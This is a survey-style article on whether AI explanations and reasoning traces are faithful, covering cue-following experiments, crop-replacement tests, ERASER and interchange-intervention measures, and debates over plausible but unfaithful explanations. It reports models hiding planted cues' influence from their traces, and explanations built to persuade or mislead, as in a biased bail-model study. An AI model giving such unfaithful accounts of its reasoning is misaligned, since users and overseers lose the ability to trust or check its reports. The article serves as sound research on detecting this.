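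Asking the model to give its visual evidence and acknowledge any cues didn't solve the problem. On 40 polygon scenes, silent errors fell from 6 to 0, but total errors stayed at 39. On 65 recoloured photographs, the share of answers that followed the cues rose from 83.1% to 95.4%.

Small numbers of runs with newer commercial models gave very mixed results. In each case, the model had answered correctly without cues, and the picture and text then both pointed to the same wrong answer.

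| Model | Task | Followed the cues | Followed them without mentioning either |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | Comparing the style or similarity of pictures | 19 of 22 | 19 |
| gpt-6-luna | Colours of polygons | 12 of 34 | 6 |
| gpt-6-luna | Recoloured photographs | 0 of 48 | 0 |
| claude-haiku-5-5 | Comparing the style or similarity of pictures | 19 of 21 | 4 |
| claude-haiku-5-5 | Colours of polygons | 15 of 36 | 2 |
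| claude-haiku-5-5 | Recoloured photographs | 2 of 49 | 0 |
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | Colours of polygons | 20 of 42 | 0 |

Rahimiakbar and colleagues warn against ranking the models on this basis, since the procedures differed and the service didn't fix the model versions. But the results make it hard to assign one faithfulness rate to a model, because gpt-6-luna never followed the cues on one task and followed them on another without mentioning them in its written reasoning.

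Zaman and Srivastava argue in a 2026 paper that a trace can be faithful without mentioning a cue, because the cue may influence the answer through the written steps. In the polygon task, the marks might cause the model to write "the octagon is red", and that sentence might then cause it to choose "red". The trace would give the last step correctly but leave out the marks' influence.

This is a fair objection to calling the whole trace false, and it fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness is a matter of degree. The objection is weaker for provenance evidence. A person who reads "the octagon is red" will assume the model got the colour from the octagon. The octagon was purple, and the model had named its colour correctly before the researchers added the marks. The sentence may have played a role in choosing the option, but it gives the wrong source for the colour.

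### Traces that contain pictures

Some newer models add pictures to their traces, an approach often called "thinking with images". The model writes the coordinates of a region, a program crops and enlarges it, and the crop joins the sequence as further image tokens. Anyone can look at the region the model chose, but that doesn't guarantee good evidence of how the model reached its answer, because the sequence still contains the whole picture and the answer may not depend on the crop.

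Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tested two such models, DeepEyes and PixelReasoner. They replaced each crop with one from a different place that barely overlapped it, while leaving the text of the trace unchanged. In a separate test they kept the crops and had GPT-4o insert mistakes into the text. For each change they calculated

effect = accuracy after the change − accuracy before it

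The wrong crops made little difference to accuracy and sometimes improved it slightly. The mistakes in the text had a much larger effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore the visual evidence in their traces.

The comparison isn't quite even, because an inserted mistake asserts something false, while a misplaced crop may just show something irrelevant. The unchanged text may also already state what the original crop showed, and the model still has the full picture. In these cases the crop could have shaped the trace when the model wrote it, even though replacing it later has no effect. Average accuracy can also hide changes that cancel out. The experiment shows that the models could do without the correct crops, but not that they never used them.

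Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid much of this difficulty in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* by examining what the model writes right after it receives a crop. They used V*, a benchmark that requires finding small objects in detailed pictures. They replaced the model's first crop with one that either contained the object or missed it, then recorded whether the next step reported seeing the object.

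| Model | Reports the object when the crop lacks it | Denies the object when the crop shows it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% |
| PixelReasoner | 56.9% | 2.3% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% |

DeepEyes reported the object almost regardless of the crop. In one example, it did so after receiving a black image, and PixelReasoner did so after receiving a random one. CodeV made the opposite mistake of failing to report an object that was in the crop, although its developers had rewarded it for zooming in on the correct region. A trace can therefore include the right part of the picture but describe it wrongly. Even if the whole picture was also sufficient for an answer, these statements are wrong because they are about the crop.

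All three models zoomed in when answering more than 94% of questions, but this improved their accuracy by at most 3 percentage points and sometimes reduced it. Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training to see how the habit developed. During training, the model's accuracy on V* without zooming rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, and the rate at which it reported the object in crops that did not contain it rose from 51.7% to 100%. They suspect that the model learned to answer many training questions from the whole picture and so was not penalised for misreading the crop.

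To test this, they trained a model called FaithTWI on questions for which the crop made a difference. As training progressed, they kept selecting questions that met the condition

accuracy with the picture and the correct crop − accuracy with the picture alone ≥ δ

where δ is a minimum improvement. A further reward encouraged the model to answer directly when it didn't need to zoom. In the test with replaced crops, FaithTWI reported a missing object 2.2% of the time and denied a visible one 8.7% of the time. With crops it had chosen itself, it still reported the object in 18.2% of those that missed it. Its accuracy on V* was 90.1%, compared with 78.5% for the model it started from.

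Zhao and colleagues call a trace faithful if it agrees with the crop, which is a narrower requirement than reporting how the model reached its answer. A model could describe every crop correctly and still base its answer on the whole image. Their selection of questions makes this less likely, because a model that ignored the crops would get more of the training questions wrong and receive less reward.

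## How can both parts of an explanation be tested?

Zhao and colleagues could tell that a model's statement about a crop was wrong because they had replaced the crop themselves. The same approach works for a whole explanation once someone restates it as claims about what would change the output. The kingfisher explanation implies that the model would be less likely to output "kingfisher" without the blue back and the long bill, and also less likely to do so with a different general fact about kingfishers. If the explanation identifies which part of the network represents the bill, it also implies that changing this internal state would change the label in a particular way.

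These claims lead to a series of experiments:

| Change | Expected result if the explanation is faithful |
|---|---|
| Mask the blue back and the bill | The label often changes |
| Mask an uncited region of the same size | The label changes much less often |
| Reverse the cited fact | The label often changes |
| Replace the internal state said to carry the length of the bill | The label changes to the one that the explanation implies |
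| Make a change for which a plausible rival explanation predicts something else | The result fits the explanation and not the rival |

Researchers should write down the results they expect before running an experiment, because people can make almost any result fit an explanation afterwards. Some explanations fail at this stage. For example, "The model considered the bird's overall appearance" is compatible with nearly every outcome, so no experiment could support it much.

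### An example with 200 photographs

Suppose a model labels 200 photographs "kingfisher" and gives the same explanation each time. It can read a database of facts about birds, and the cited fact is one of the entries. These results are invented:

| Change | Labels that change | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mask the cited region | 150 of 200 | 75% |
| Mask a control region of the same size | 40 of 200 | 20% |
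| Reverse the cited fact in the database | 6 of 200 | 3% |

Any mask makes a picture look unnatural, and masking the control region shows roughly how many labels change for that reason alone. Even if all 40 of those photographs are also among the 150, at least 110 changed label only when the mask covered the cited region, which supports the claim about the evidence.

But the mask removed everything in the region, including the bird's outline. Another explanation, that the model responds to the outline and ignores colour, predicts roughly the same 150 changes. Painting the back brown without altering its shape would distinguish the two explanations, because only the original one implies that the label should often change.

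The claim about knowledge gains almost no support. The database now contains "Kingfishers have brown backs and short bills", yet the model still outputs "kingfisher" for 194 birds with blue backs and long bills. The six labels that changed may belong to photographs for which the decision was close and the entry made the difference, or the changes may have nothing to do with the content of the fact. Reversing an entry about herons instead would show how many labels change when an unrelated entry is edited.

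The 194 unchanged labels don't prove that the model lacks the fact, because its weights may contain the same association and override the database. The model might also ignore the database altogether. To check this, researchers could add to the database an invented species that can't have been in the training data, then see whether reversing its entry changes the label. If the label changes, the model can use the database but probably didn't need it for kingfishers.

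A more demanding experiment changes the picture and the fact together:

| Photograph | Database entry for kingfishers | Label if the model applies the entry | Label if it ignores the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue back, long bill | Blue backs, long bills | Kingfisher | Kingfisher |
| Blue back, long bill | Brown backs, short bills | Something else | Kingfisher |
| Edited to brown back, short bill | Blue backs, long bills | Something else | Something else |
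| Edited to brown back, short bill | Brown backs, short bills | Kingfisher | Something else |

The last row is the most informative. A clumsy edit could easily stop a model from outputting "kingfisher", but it is unlikely to restore the label only when the database entry matches the edited bird.

### Is the evidence necessary, and is it enough?

Counting changed labels misses smaller effects, such as a fall in the model's confidence from 0.95 to 0.60. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a set of tests for language models, propose two measures based on probabilities. Let m(x)ⱼ be the probability that the model gives its predicted label j for the input x, and let r be the evidence that the explanation cites. Then

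comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x without r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r alone)ⱼ

High comprehensiveness means that the model needed the cited evidence. For sufficiency, a lower value is better, because it means that the cited evidence alone keeps the model nearly as confident as it was with the whole input. For example, if a model gives "kingfisher" a probability of 0.90 for the whole photograph, 0.30 without the back and bill, and 0.85 for the back and bill alone, comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05.

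It is useful to have both measures when evidence is redundant. Consider again the detector that responds to a blue back or an orange breast and the one that requires both, and suppose that the explanation cites only the back:

| Measure | Either feature is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0 | 1 |
| Sufficiency | 0 | 1 |

The first detector responds to the back alone, but it can also respond without it. The second detector needs the back and something else. Integrated gradients and Shapley values gave the two detectors identical scores.

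DeYoung and colleagues also applied their measures to methods that score every word, by removing between 1% and 50% of the words in order of importance and averaging the results. They included random scores as a control. These are the averages for e-SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from the other:

| Source of the scores | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
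|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradients | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.081 | 0.487 |

Random scores reached a comprehensiveness of 0.081, so attention's 0.105 is weak evidence that it finds the important words. On sufficiency, attention did worse than random scores.

On film reviews, attention matched the words that people had marked as evidence better than LIME did, with an agreement score of 0.417 against 0.280. But LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, 0.187 against 0.129. A comparison based only on agreement with people would have favored attention, even though it was less faithful by comprehensiveness.

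Both measures require separating the cited evidence from the rest of the input, either to remove it or to keep it alone. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests assume that parts of the input contribute independently of each other, though the two researchers don't necessarily endorse this assumption. A network trained on whole birds may fail to classify a bill shown alone, so poor sufficiency doesn't always mean that the explanation left something out.

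### Swapping one internal state

Masks and edits test claims about the input. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses interchange interventions to test claims about what happens inside a network. These interventions copy an internal state from one run of the network into another.

Their introductory example is a network that receives three numbers and outputs their sum. The proposed explanation is that it adds the first two numbers, stores the result at a location L, and then adds the third. For the input (1, 2, 3), the output is 6. For (4, 5, 6), the explanation implies that L holds 4 + 5 = 9. The researchers run the network on (1, 2, 3) again but replace the state at L with the one from (4, 5, 6). If the explanation is right, the output should be

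9 + 3 = 12

An output of 6 would suggest that the network doesn't use what is stored at L. An output of 15 would suggest that L holds the sum of all three numbers.

The same swap could test part of the kingfisher explanation. Suppose the explanation is that a particular state carries the length of the bill, and that the model outputs "blue jay" for a blue back with a short bill. Researchers could run the model on a kingfisher but copy in this state from a run on a sparrow, which has a brown back and a short bill. If the explanation is right, the model should output "blue jay", although neither photograph shows one. If it outputs "sparrow", the state carries more than bill length, perhaps the whole identity of the bird.

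One swap could succeed by chance, so researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = swaps after which the output matches the prediction / all swaps tested

An IIA of 1 means that every prediction was right. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses IIA to measure how closely a simple account approximates a network.

The choice of pairs can inflate the score. If 70 of 100 swaps exchange one long bill for another, the explanation predicts no change in those cases, and a state with no effect on the output would score at least 0.70. It is safer to report a separate score for the swaps that should change the output.

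Geiger and colleagues tried the method on language models that had to compare logically complicated sentences. A model based on BERT, a widely used language network, was right 88% of the time, compared with 46% for an older type of network. Swaps showed that the BERT model partly followed the tree-shaped procedure used to label the sentences, but there was no sign of this in the older model.

They consider this better evidence than a probe, the kind of classifier that Ben-Levi and colleagues trained on internal activations. A probe may find information that the network never uses, and they build a small network in which this happens.

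Researchers also use swaps in training. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) presents a way to train a network so that its internal states play the roles of the variables in a chosen causal model. *CAuSE* uses this kind of training for written explanations of classifiers. It makes matching swaps in two networks and penalises the difference between their resulting output probabilities. This should tie the explanation more closely to the classifier, but a fair test would need swaps that weren't used in training.

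### When the fact is in the weights

If the background knowledge is stored in a database, a tester can change the cited fact by editing one entry. A network that has learned the fact from examples has no such entry, and it may be unclear what it means to say that the network knows the fact. For a network that labels birds, knowing that kingfishers have blue backs and long bills might only be a tendency to output "kingfisher" when it detects those features. The claim about knowledge would then add almost nothing to the claim about evidence.

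To test the general fact separately, researchers need a consequence that follows only if the model uses that fact. For a vision-language model, one candidate is that recognising a kingfisher depends on the same stored association as answering the written question "What colour is a kingfisher's back?" Researchers can test for this shared dependence in at least three ways, each of which has side effects.

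Researchers could edit the weights until the model writes that kingfishers have brown backs, then show it the original photographs. A changed label would suggest that writing the fact and recognizing the bird use some of the same parts of the network. But the edit might have damaged what the model had learned about blue jays, or about blue backs in general. Researchers would have to test the model on other birds and compare the results with the effect of an equally large edit to an unrelated fact. If the label stays the same, the edit may have affected only the part of the network that writes sentences.

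Retraining without the fact avoids altering a finished network, but the fact is hard to leave out. Every labelled photograph of a kingfisher shows it, and without those photographs the model couldn't learn to recognise the bird. Removing only the sentences about kingfishers is more practical. But, as in heat-map tests that use retraining, this produces a different network from the one being explained. Retraining can therefore show that the sentences generally affect models of this type, but not that the original model used the fact for a particular photograph.

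The remaining option is to find the relevant state inside the network and change it during a single run. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes such an experiment with a language model. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and an internal feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one associated with California, the model answered "Sacramento".

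This is good evidence that the answer depended on an intermediate step about the state. The experiment changed which state the model was working with, and the model then gave that state's capital. It didn't change the model's knowledge that Austin is the capital of Texas. Similarly, a swap could show that the kingfisher label depends on an internal representation of bill length, without showing how the network stores the link between long bills and kingfishers.

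Suppressing a state such as "long bill" might also remove other information, because the same neurons can represent several concepts. Lindsey and colleagues found the Texas feature in a second network trained to imitate the original model. Šekrst and Geld regard this as a limitation but not a fatal one, because the researchers measured the effect on the original model's answer. Each such analysis also takes a lot of human work.

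### Testing what a model writes

Written explanations rarely mark which input words they depend on, so researchers can't just delete the top-ranked evidence. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) instead insert words into the input until the prediction changes, then check whether the new explanation mentions any of the inserted words.

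In one example, the model had to classify whether a description of a man in a black suit playing an instrument supported or contradicted "A tall person in a suit". Its answer was "neutral", with the explanation that not all men are tall. When the researchers changed the quoted text to "A tall person in a blue suit", the answer became "contradiction" and the explanation became "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention blue.

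Unlike planted hints, these insertions can be ordinary details. Atanasova and colleagues searched for them by inserting random words and by using an editing program they had trained for this. On three collections of questions, they tested four ways of training a small language model to explain itself. In 31% to 59% of the examples, they found an insertion that changed the prediction but was missing from the explanation.

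They warn against reading this as an overall rate of unfaithfulness. The test covers only explanations given after an insertion, and an inserted word could also affect the output indirectly, by drawing the model's attention to another part of the sentence. They think the explanation should mention the word even then.

The result also depends on how many insertions the researchers try. If each insertion independently has a 5% chance of exposing an explanation, 16 attempts would expose 56% of explanations and 20 would expose 64%. Atanasova and colleagues tried 16 insertions per example with each search method, while *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses 20, so rates from different papers are hard to compare.

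Another test by Atanasova and colleagues comes closer to testing sufficiency. They build a new input from the reasons in the explanation and check whether the model makes the same prediction. For example, a model explained its prediction of "neutral" by writing that people who are talking aren't necessarily having a chat. When given a new input built from that reason, "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it predicted instead that the second sentence followed from the first.

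This would be difficult with pictures. Researchers could ask an image generator for "a bird with a blue back and a long bill" and see whether the recognition model outputs "kingfisher". But the generator might well add an orange breast, because birds of that description in its training data had one.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) tests only the text of an explanation. A model answers a question from the explanation alone, a program makes the smallest edits to the explanation that should lead to a different answer, and the model answers again. If the answer changes as intended, the explanation contains information that determines a reader's answer. This doesn't establish that the model relied on that information when it originally answered the question.

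Other tests alter a reasoning trace by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, or replacing part of it with filler. The model passes if its answer changes. It would fail if it corrected the inserted mistake or could answer the question without written steps.

### Comparing what drives the answer and the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that all of these tests check whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other after someone edits the input, and that none measures faithfulness. A faithful explanation should pass, but so could an explanation produced by a different internal process from the one that produced the answer.

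Their own measure, CC-SHAP, needs no edits designed to change the answer. It uses Shapley values to estimate how much each input token contributed to the answer, and then how much each contributed to the explanation. To compare outputs of different lengths, it first converts the contributions to shares. If φⱼᵗ is the contribution of input token j to output token t, its share is

rⱼᵗ = φⱼᵗ / Σᵢ |φᵢᵗ|

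CC-SHAP then averages the shares over the whole output. Its value is 1 if the answer and the explanation have identical contribution patterns, 0 if the patterns are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. Parcalabescu and Frank call it another measure of self-consistency, although it gets a little closer to how the model processes the input.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, extended this work to four open vision-language models from 2023 and 2024. They also calculated the image's share of the total contribution:

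image share = Σ |φⱼ| over image tokens / Σ |φⱼ| over all tokens

When the models answered questions about photographs, the image's share was only 3% to 15%. It rose by 1 to 30 percentage points when they wrote explanations, and the rise was larger for reasoning written before the answer than for explanations written after it. On a multiple-choice benchmark, three of the four models had negative CC-SHAP scores. Parcalabescu and Frank ask why a model would rely little on the image when answering, then rely on it more to explain a decision it had already made.

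One possible reason is that answering and explaining are different tasks. Choosing option A or B depends heavily on the options' wording, while describing a blue back requires visual detail, so we should expect some difference even when the explanation is accurate. But if the answer came mostly from the question's wording, an explanation that mentions only the bird misleads readers about its source.

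A high CC-SHAP score wouldn't be conclusive either, because CC-SHAP compares where the information came from without checking what the explanation says about it. The same patches could contribute to the answer "kingfisher" and to the false statement that the bird has a red back.

### How far do the tests agree?

Parcalabescu and Frank ran CC-SHAP and earlier tests on the same 11 language models and five tasks, and the tests gave widely different results. CC-SHAP agreed most with the insertion test. In their later work on vision-language models, several editing tests gave scores of either 0% or 100% on open-ended questions.

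Those extreme scores probably reflect the tests more than the models. When a model can answer with any phrase, it is hard to decide whether its answer has changed. One model answered that a horse was "on the sidewalk", then answered "city intersection" after the researchers inserted "trial and error" into the question. Both could describe the same place. Parcalabescu and Frank found the tests more meaningful for multiple-choice questions, where it is clear whether the answer has changed.

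The two tests by Atanasova and colleagues also produced different results. The test that rebuilt inputs found many more unfaithful explanations on ComVE, a common-sense dataset, than on e-SNLI, while the insertion test found a smaller difference.

Some disagreement between tests is reasonable, because an explanation can leave out an inserted word and still give sufficient reasons for the original answer. "Faithful according to a test" is therefore too vague to be useful without the name of the test and the claim it addressed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes a framework for checking how reliable existing measures for reasoning traces are.

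### Several explanations can pass the same test

Even if an account of a network's internal steps passes every swap, other accounts may pass too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network calculated XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

A network can calculate XOR in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 but not both. It could also check whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. These methods give the same outputs through different intermediate steps, so one might expect interchange interventions to distinguish them.

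Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate methods on a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, and both reached an IIA of 1. In total, they found 159 ways to match the methods' steps perfectly to the network's neurons. They also searched for circuits, parts of the network that give the right outputs when the rest is removed, and found 85, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each.

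The median number of interpretations of circuits rose from 38 in networks with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but training on more than four did not noticeably reduce it further. The final layers of a larger network, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, contained 3,209 valid circuits.

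All these networks are tiny compared with a modern recognition model, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large models may behave differently. But they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger ones should show why.

This matters more for background knowledge than for visual evidence. Competing accounts of the same network must predict the same outputs for the inputs tested, so they don't cast doubt on the finding that masking the bill changes the label. They differ on the steps between input and output. A claim that the model applied a particular fact stored in its weights concerns those steps, and another account may fit the results of the swaps equally well.

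Some researchers don't mind having several valid accounts, provided that each one predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it. That may be enough for someone who wants to correct the model's mistakes, but it doesn't establish whether the sentence under this photograph describes how the model reached its output.

Swaps can also give the predicted result for the wrong reason. Méloux and colleagues recount a dispute in which Makelov and colleagues (2023) warned that an intervention may activate a dormant pathway, one that the network doesn't normally use. For example, copying in a "short bill" state might change the label to "blue jay" through connections that play no part when the model sees an ordinary blue jay. The experiment would then seem to confirm the explanation without showing how the model normally works. Wu and colleagues (2024) replied, among other things, that explanations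 found in this way can still be used to predict and control the model's behaviour.

### Could the test have failed?

A natural language autoencoder translates a network's internal state into English. One copy of a language model writes a description of the state, and another tries to reconstruct the state from the description. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate. The usual measure is the fraction of variance explained:

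FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction / average squared error of always guessing the mean state)

For three of Anthropic's Claude models, the FVE was about 0.6 to 0.8. Šekrst and Geld argue that even a perfect score would not show that a description is faithful. In one of their examples, the description is that a state responds to apologetic words such as "sorry" and is where the model decides to break bad news gently. The first claim may be enough to identify the state, so the second claim, about what the state does, could be false without making the reconstruction worse.

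Their argument relies on idealised examples, but some results from the developers of the method are consistent with it. Removing true statements about the input text from the descriptions harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones. But removing false statements related to the text did more harm than removing unrelated false ones, so even a false statement can help the reconstruction if it is related to the text. The developers didn't test statements about the model's own reasoning in this way. They recommend treating the descriptions as hypotheses, and they used other methods to check their main findings.

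In one of those checks, a description indicated that the model was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The developers changed the word to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed a state from each version, and used the difference to alter the model's internal state. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. If the state had not influenced the rhyme, the change should not have had this effect.

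Šekrst and Geld propose using this kind of check routinely. Suppose a description of the bird model reads, "This state represents a long bill, and the model uses it to apply the fact that kingfishers have long bills." Researchers could edit the second half and reconstruct the state from the edited description. If the reconstruction doesn't change, a good score doesn't support the claim that the model uses the fact, and researchers should mark that claim as unverified. If it does change, they can put the new state into the network and see whether the label changes as the edited description implies.

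## Is a plausible but unfaithful explanation still worth having?

Most people who see an explanation can't test it by swapping the network's internal states or rerunning the network on a hundred altered pictures. A doctor who receives a diagnosis with a heat map and a sentence of reasons, for example, usually lacks the time and access. Researchers disagree about whether a merely plausible explanation is better for her than none.

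### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts and hospitals should use models that people can understand directly. She mainly criticizes explanations from a second, simpler model built to imitate the original model. She argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original completely, it would be the same model and the original would be unnecessary.

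An explanation model that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. Rudin concludes that people can't trust the explanations, and so can't trust the original model either. The explanations may be wrong more than 10% of the time, because the two models could give the same output for different reasons.

In Rudin's example from criminal justice, a model might use age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether people will be arrested again. Age and criminal history are both correlated with race in the data she has worked with, so an explanation model could imitate the predictions fairly well with a rule about race. The explanation given to a defendant would then be that the model predicted his arrest because he is black, which is false. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use,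 when it treated a simple model that depended on race as evidence of how COMPAS works.

Heat maps have a different weakness. They don't show what the model does with the region they mark. For one photograph of a husky, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked nearly the same. Rudin criticises researchers for showing only the map for the correct label, since a reader who saw both would realise how little either explains.

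Rudin's alternative works well for criminal records. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about a person, but Rudin reports that three if-then rules about age and past crimes predict new arrests just as accurately. The columns in such records have obvious meanings, unlike pixels. Rudin believes that image models can also be made partly interpretable without losing accuracy. However, in concept bottleneck models and prototype networks, the steps are visible but can still mislead people about what they mean.

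Her argument that explanations must be wrong also applies only to explanations that stand in for the whole model. An explanation that makes a limited claim, such as "The label changes if you cover the bill", can still be true.

### Training explanations to persuade

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, object to plausibility as a goal. People explain things for many reasons, including to teach and to persuade, but someone who asks how a model reached its decision wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was right. Developers who reward a model for convincing explanations therefore work against that person. The conflict is worst when the model is wrong, and they compare it to the difference between an innocent mistake and a lie. They conclude that pursuing plausibility is an ethical issue.

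They illustrate this with an invented review of a film about the history of Iran. The reviewer found the film interesting but was disappointed that it was so short. In the system, a selector chooses words from the review, and a classifier labels the review using only those words. Developers have trained the selector to choose words that people would give as reasons. It chooses "disappointed" because the review mentions "Iran", a word that often appears in negative reviews in the training data. The classifier then outputs "negative". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the result, but a reader who saw only "disappointed" highlighted would think the system had understandably misread that word.

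The word "lie" suggests an intention that the system may not have. The developers chose the training objective, and the explanation misleads the reader whatever we call it. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest elsewhere that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible kind for a judge who believes it reflects the model's reasoning.

Jacovi and Goldberg's remedy is to present the explanation as evidence for a decision the model has already made, not as the model's original reason. The model first classifies the whole text. A second program then looks for a few words that lead the model to the same answer on their own, and checks that they do. For a photograph, the explanation could read, "The model also outputs 'kingfisher' when it receives only this region." This is true even if the model originally relied on something else.

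### Scientific idealizations

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, replies to Rudin that science is full of useful descriptions that are not strictly true. A physicist, for example, may calculate the path of a ball while ignoring air resistance. Oh argues that explanations of a model can be valuable approximations too, if people acknowledge their limits and test what follows from them. Oh adds that an interpretable model is also a simplified description of the world, so Rudin already accepts imperfect descriptions.

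The comparison with physics depends on knowing the approximation's limits. The physicist knows that air will slow the ball and that the error will be much larger for a feather. A user who reads "blue back and long bill" under a photograph doesn't know when the model departs from this account. If a watermark determined the label, the explanation isn't a simplified version of the process. Oh requires people to know where an explanation departs from the truth, so the argument supports approximations that someone has tested, rather than every explanation that sounds right.

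Oh's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues (2024), who trained models on stained sections of human pancreas. Attribution methods suggested that the best model relied on several kinds of cell and on nerve structures, and not mainly on the beta cells that produce insulin. The methods also highlighted fat cells near the islets, which are clusters of hormone-producing cells. Klein and colleagues then measured the distances and found that islets were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index.

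The attributions were useful here because they led the researchers to something they could measure. The measurements would be just as good if the attributions had misdescribed the model. Oh acknowledges that the argument relies mainly on this one study and offers no measure of how much inaccuracy is acceptable.

### Reasons that someone can check

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring's *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (2026) argues from the case of human experts, whose explanations we rely on even though they often don't match the process that led to their judgements. A radiologist might recognise pneumonia at a glance and only afterwards point to a white patch in the lung. A colleague can judge whether the patch supports the diagnosis without knowing what happened in the radiologist's brain.

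The same is true of a single output from a recognition model. Suppose the photographer's watermark led the model to output "kingfisher", and a separate program wrote the line about the blue back and the long bill. A user can check the bird against a field guide and find good reason to believe the label is right. In this sense, an unfaithful explanation can justify an output.

The user can't predict from a plausible but unfaithful explanation what the model will do with the next photograph. If the same photographer takes a picture of a sparrow, the model may output "kingfisher" again. By then the user may have checked twenty explanations and found them all true, because this photographer mostly takes pictures of kingfishers. Those checks confirmed facts about the birds, but the user could easily take them as evidence that the model recognises birds by their features.

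Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a note about a manager who turns down an upgrade to the office computers, citing a lack of money. The lack of money is real and a good reason to refuse, but the manager's actual motive is fear of losing influence, so the manager would still refuse if money became available. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that such a justification can't reliably guide action. This is a large concession, because people often want explanations to learn what to expect or what to change.

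They also point to research by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. This is a real benefit, but not one of unfaithful explanations, because an explanation that leads people to correct predictions about altered inputs must be at least partly accurate about how the model responds to them.

The benefit of a checkable reason also depends on who has to check it. Someone who can confirm the blue back and the long bill could probably have named the bird without the model. The benefit is greater when evidence is hard to find but easy to recognise, as when a heat map marks a small lesion on an X-ray that a radiologist might have overlooked. A patient who can't read X-rays has no way to check the same heat map.

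The comparison with human experts has limits too. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* describes the human brain as a black box and notes that people readily rationalise their decisions afterwards, but adds that we can question a person about a decision. A colleague could ask the radiologist whether the same patch would mean pneumonia in a patient without a fever. A vision-language model can also generate an answer to that question, but the answer may be no more faithful than its first explanation. Oh sees an advantage for AI systems, because researchers can examine their internal states systematically but can't do this with an expert's intuition.

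People also have long experience with doctors' mistakes. A radiologist who gives sound reasons for one diagnosis is unlikely to base the next one on a label printed in the corner of the film. Good reasons for one of a neural network's outputs provide much weaker assurance about the next.

### What explanations do to people's trust

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether an explanation could make people trust a model they would otherwise reject. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model for bail decisions should use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two.

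Next, they randomly assigned 41 of the students to see either the model's own rules or one of three simpler rule sets that imitated the model. The students had to say whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Agreement with the model's outputs | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Imitation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
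| Imitation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Imitation with jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between 9.1% and 88% is too large to dismiss. The students trusted the model despite a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

The imitations could leave out race because other facts about a defendant carry much of the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even perfect agreement is no protection. In their proof, two features x₁ and x₂ always have the same value. The model B uses x₂, which people object to, and the explanation E uses x₁, which they accept:

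B(x₁, x₂) = 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, otherwise 0

E(x₁, x₂) = 1 if x₁ ≥ 0, otherwise 0

B and E always agree on these data, but E names the wrong feature. Similarly, if every kingfisher in a collection has a blue back and the watermark, and no other bird has either, a rule about blue backs will give the same outputs on that collection as a model that responds only to the watermark.

The study shows that readers may not be able to tell when an explanation is misleading. It doesn't show how often ordinary explanations mislead, since the researchers designed these ones to do so. Another six participants could question the model through an interactive program, for instance asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model. Six people are very few, but the result suggests that letting readers ask for the missing information may help more than warning them.

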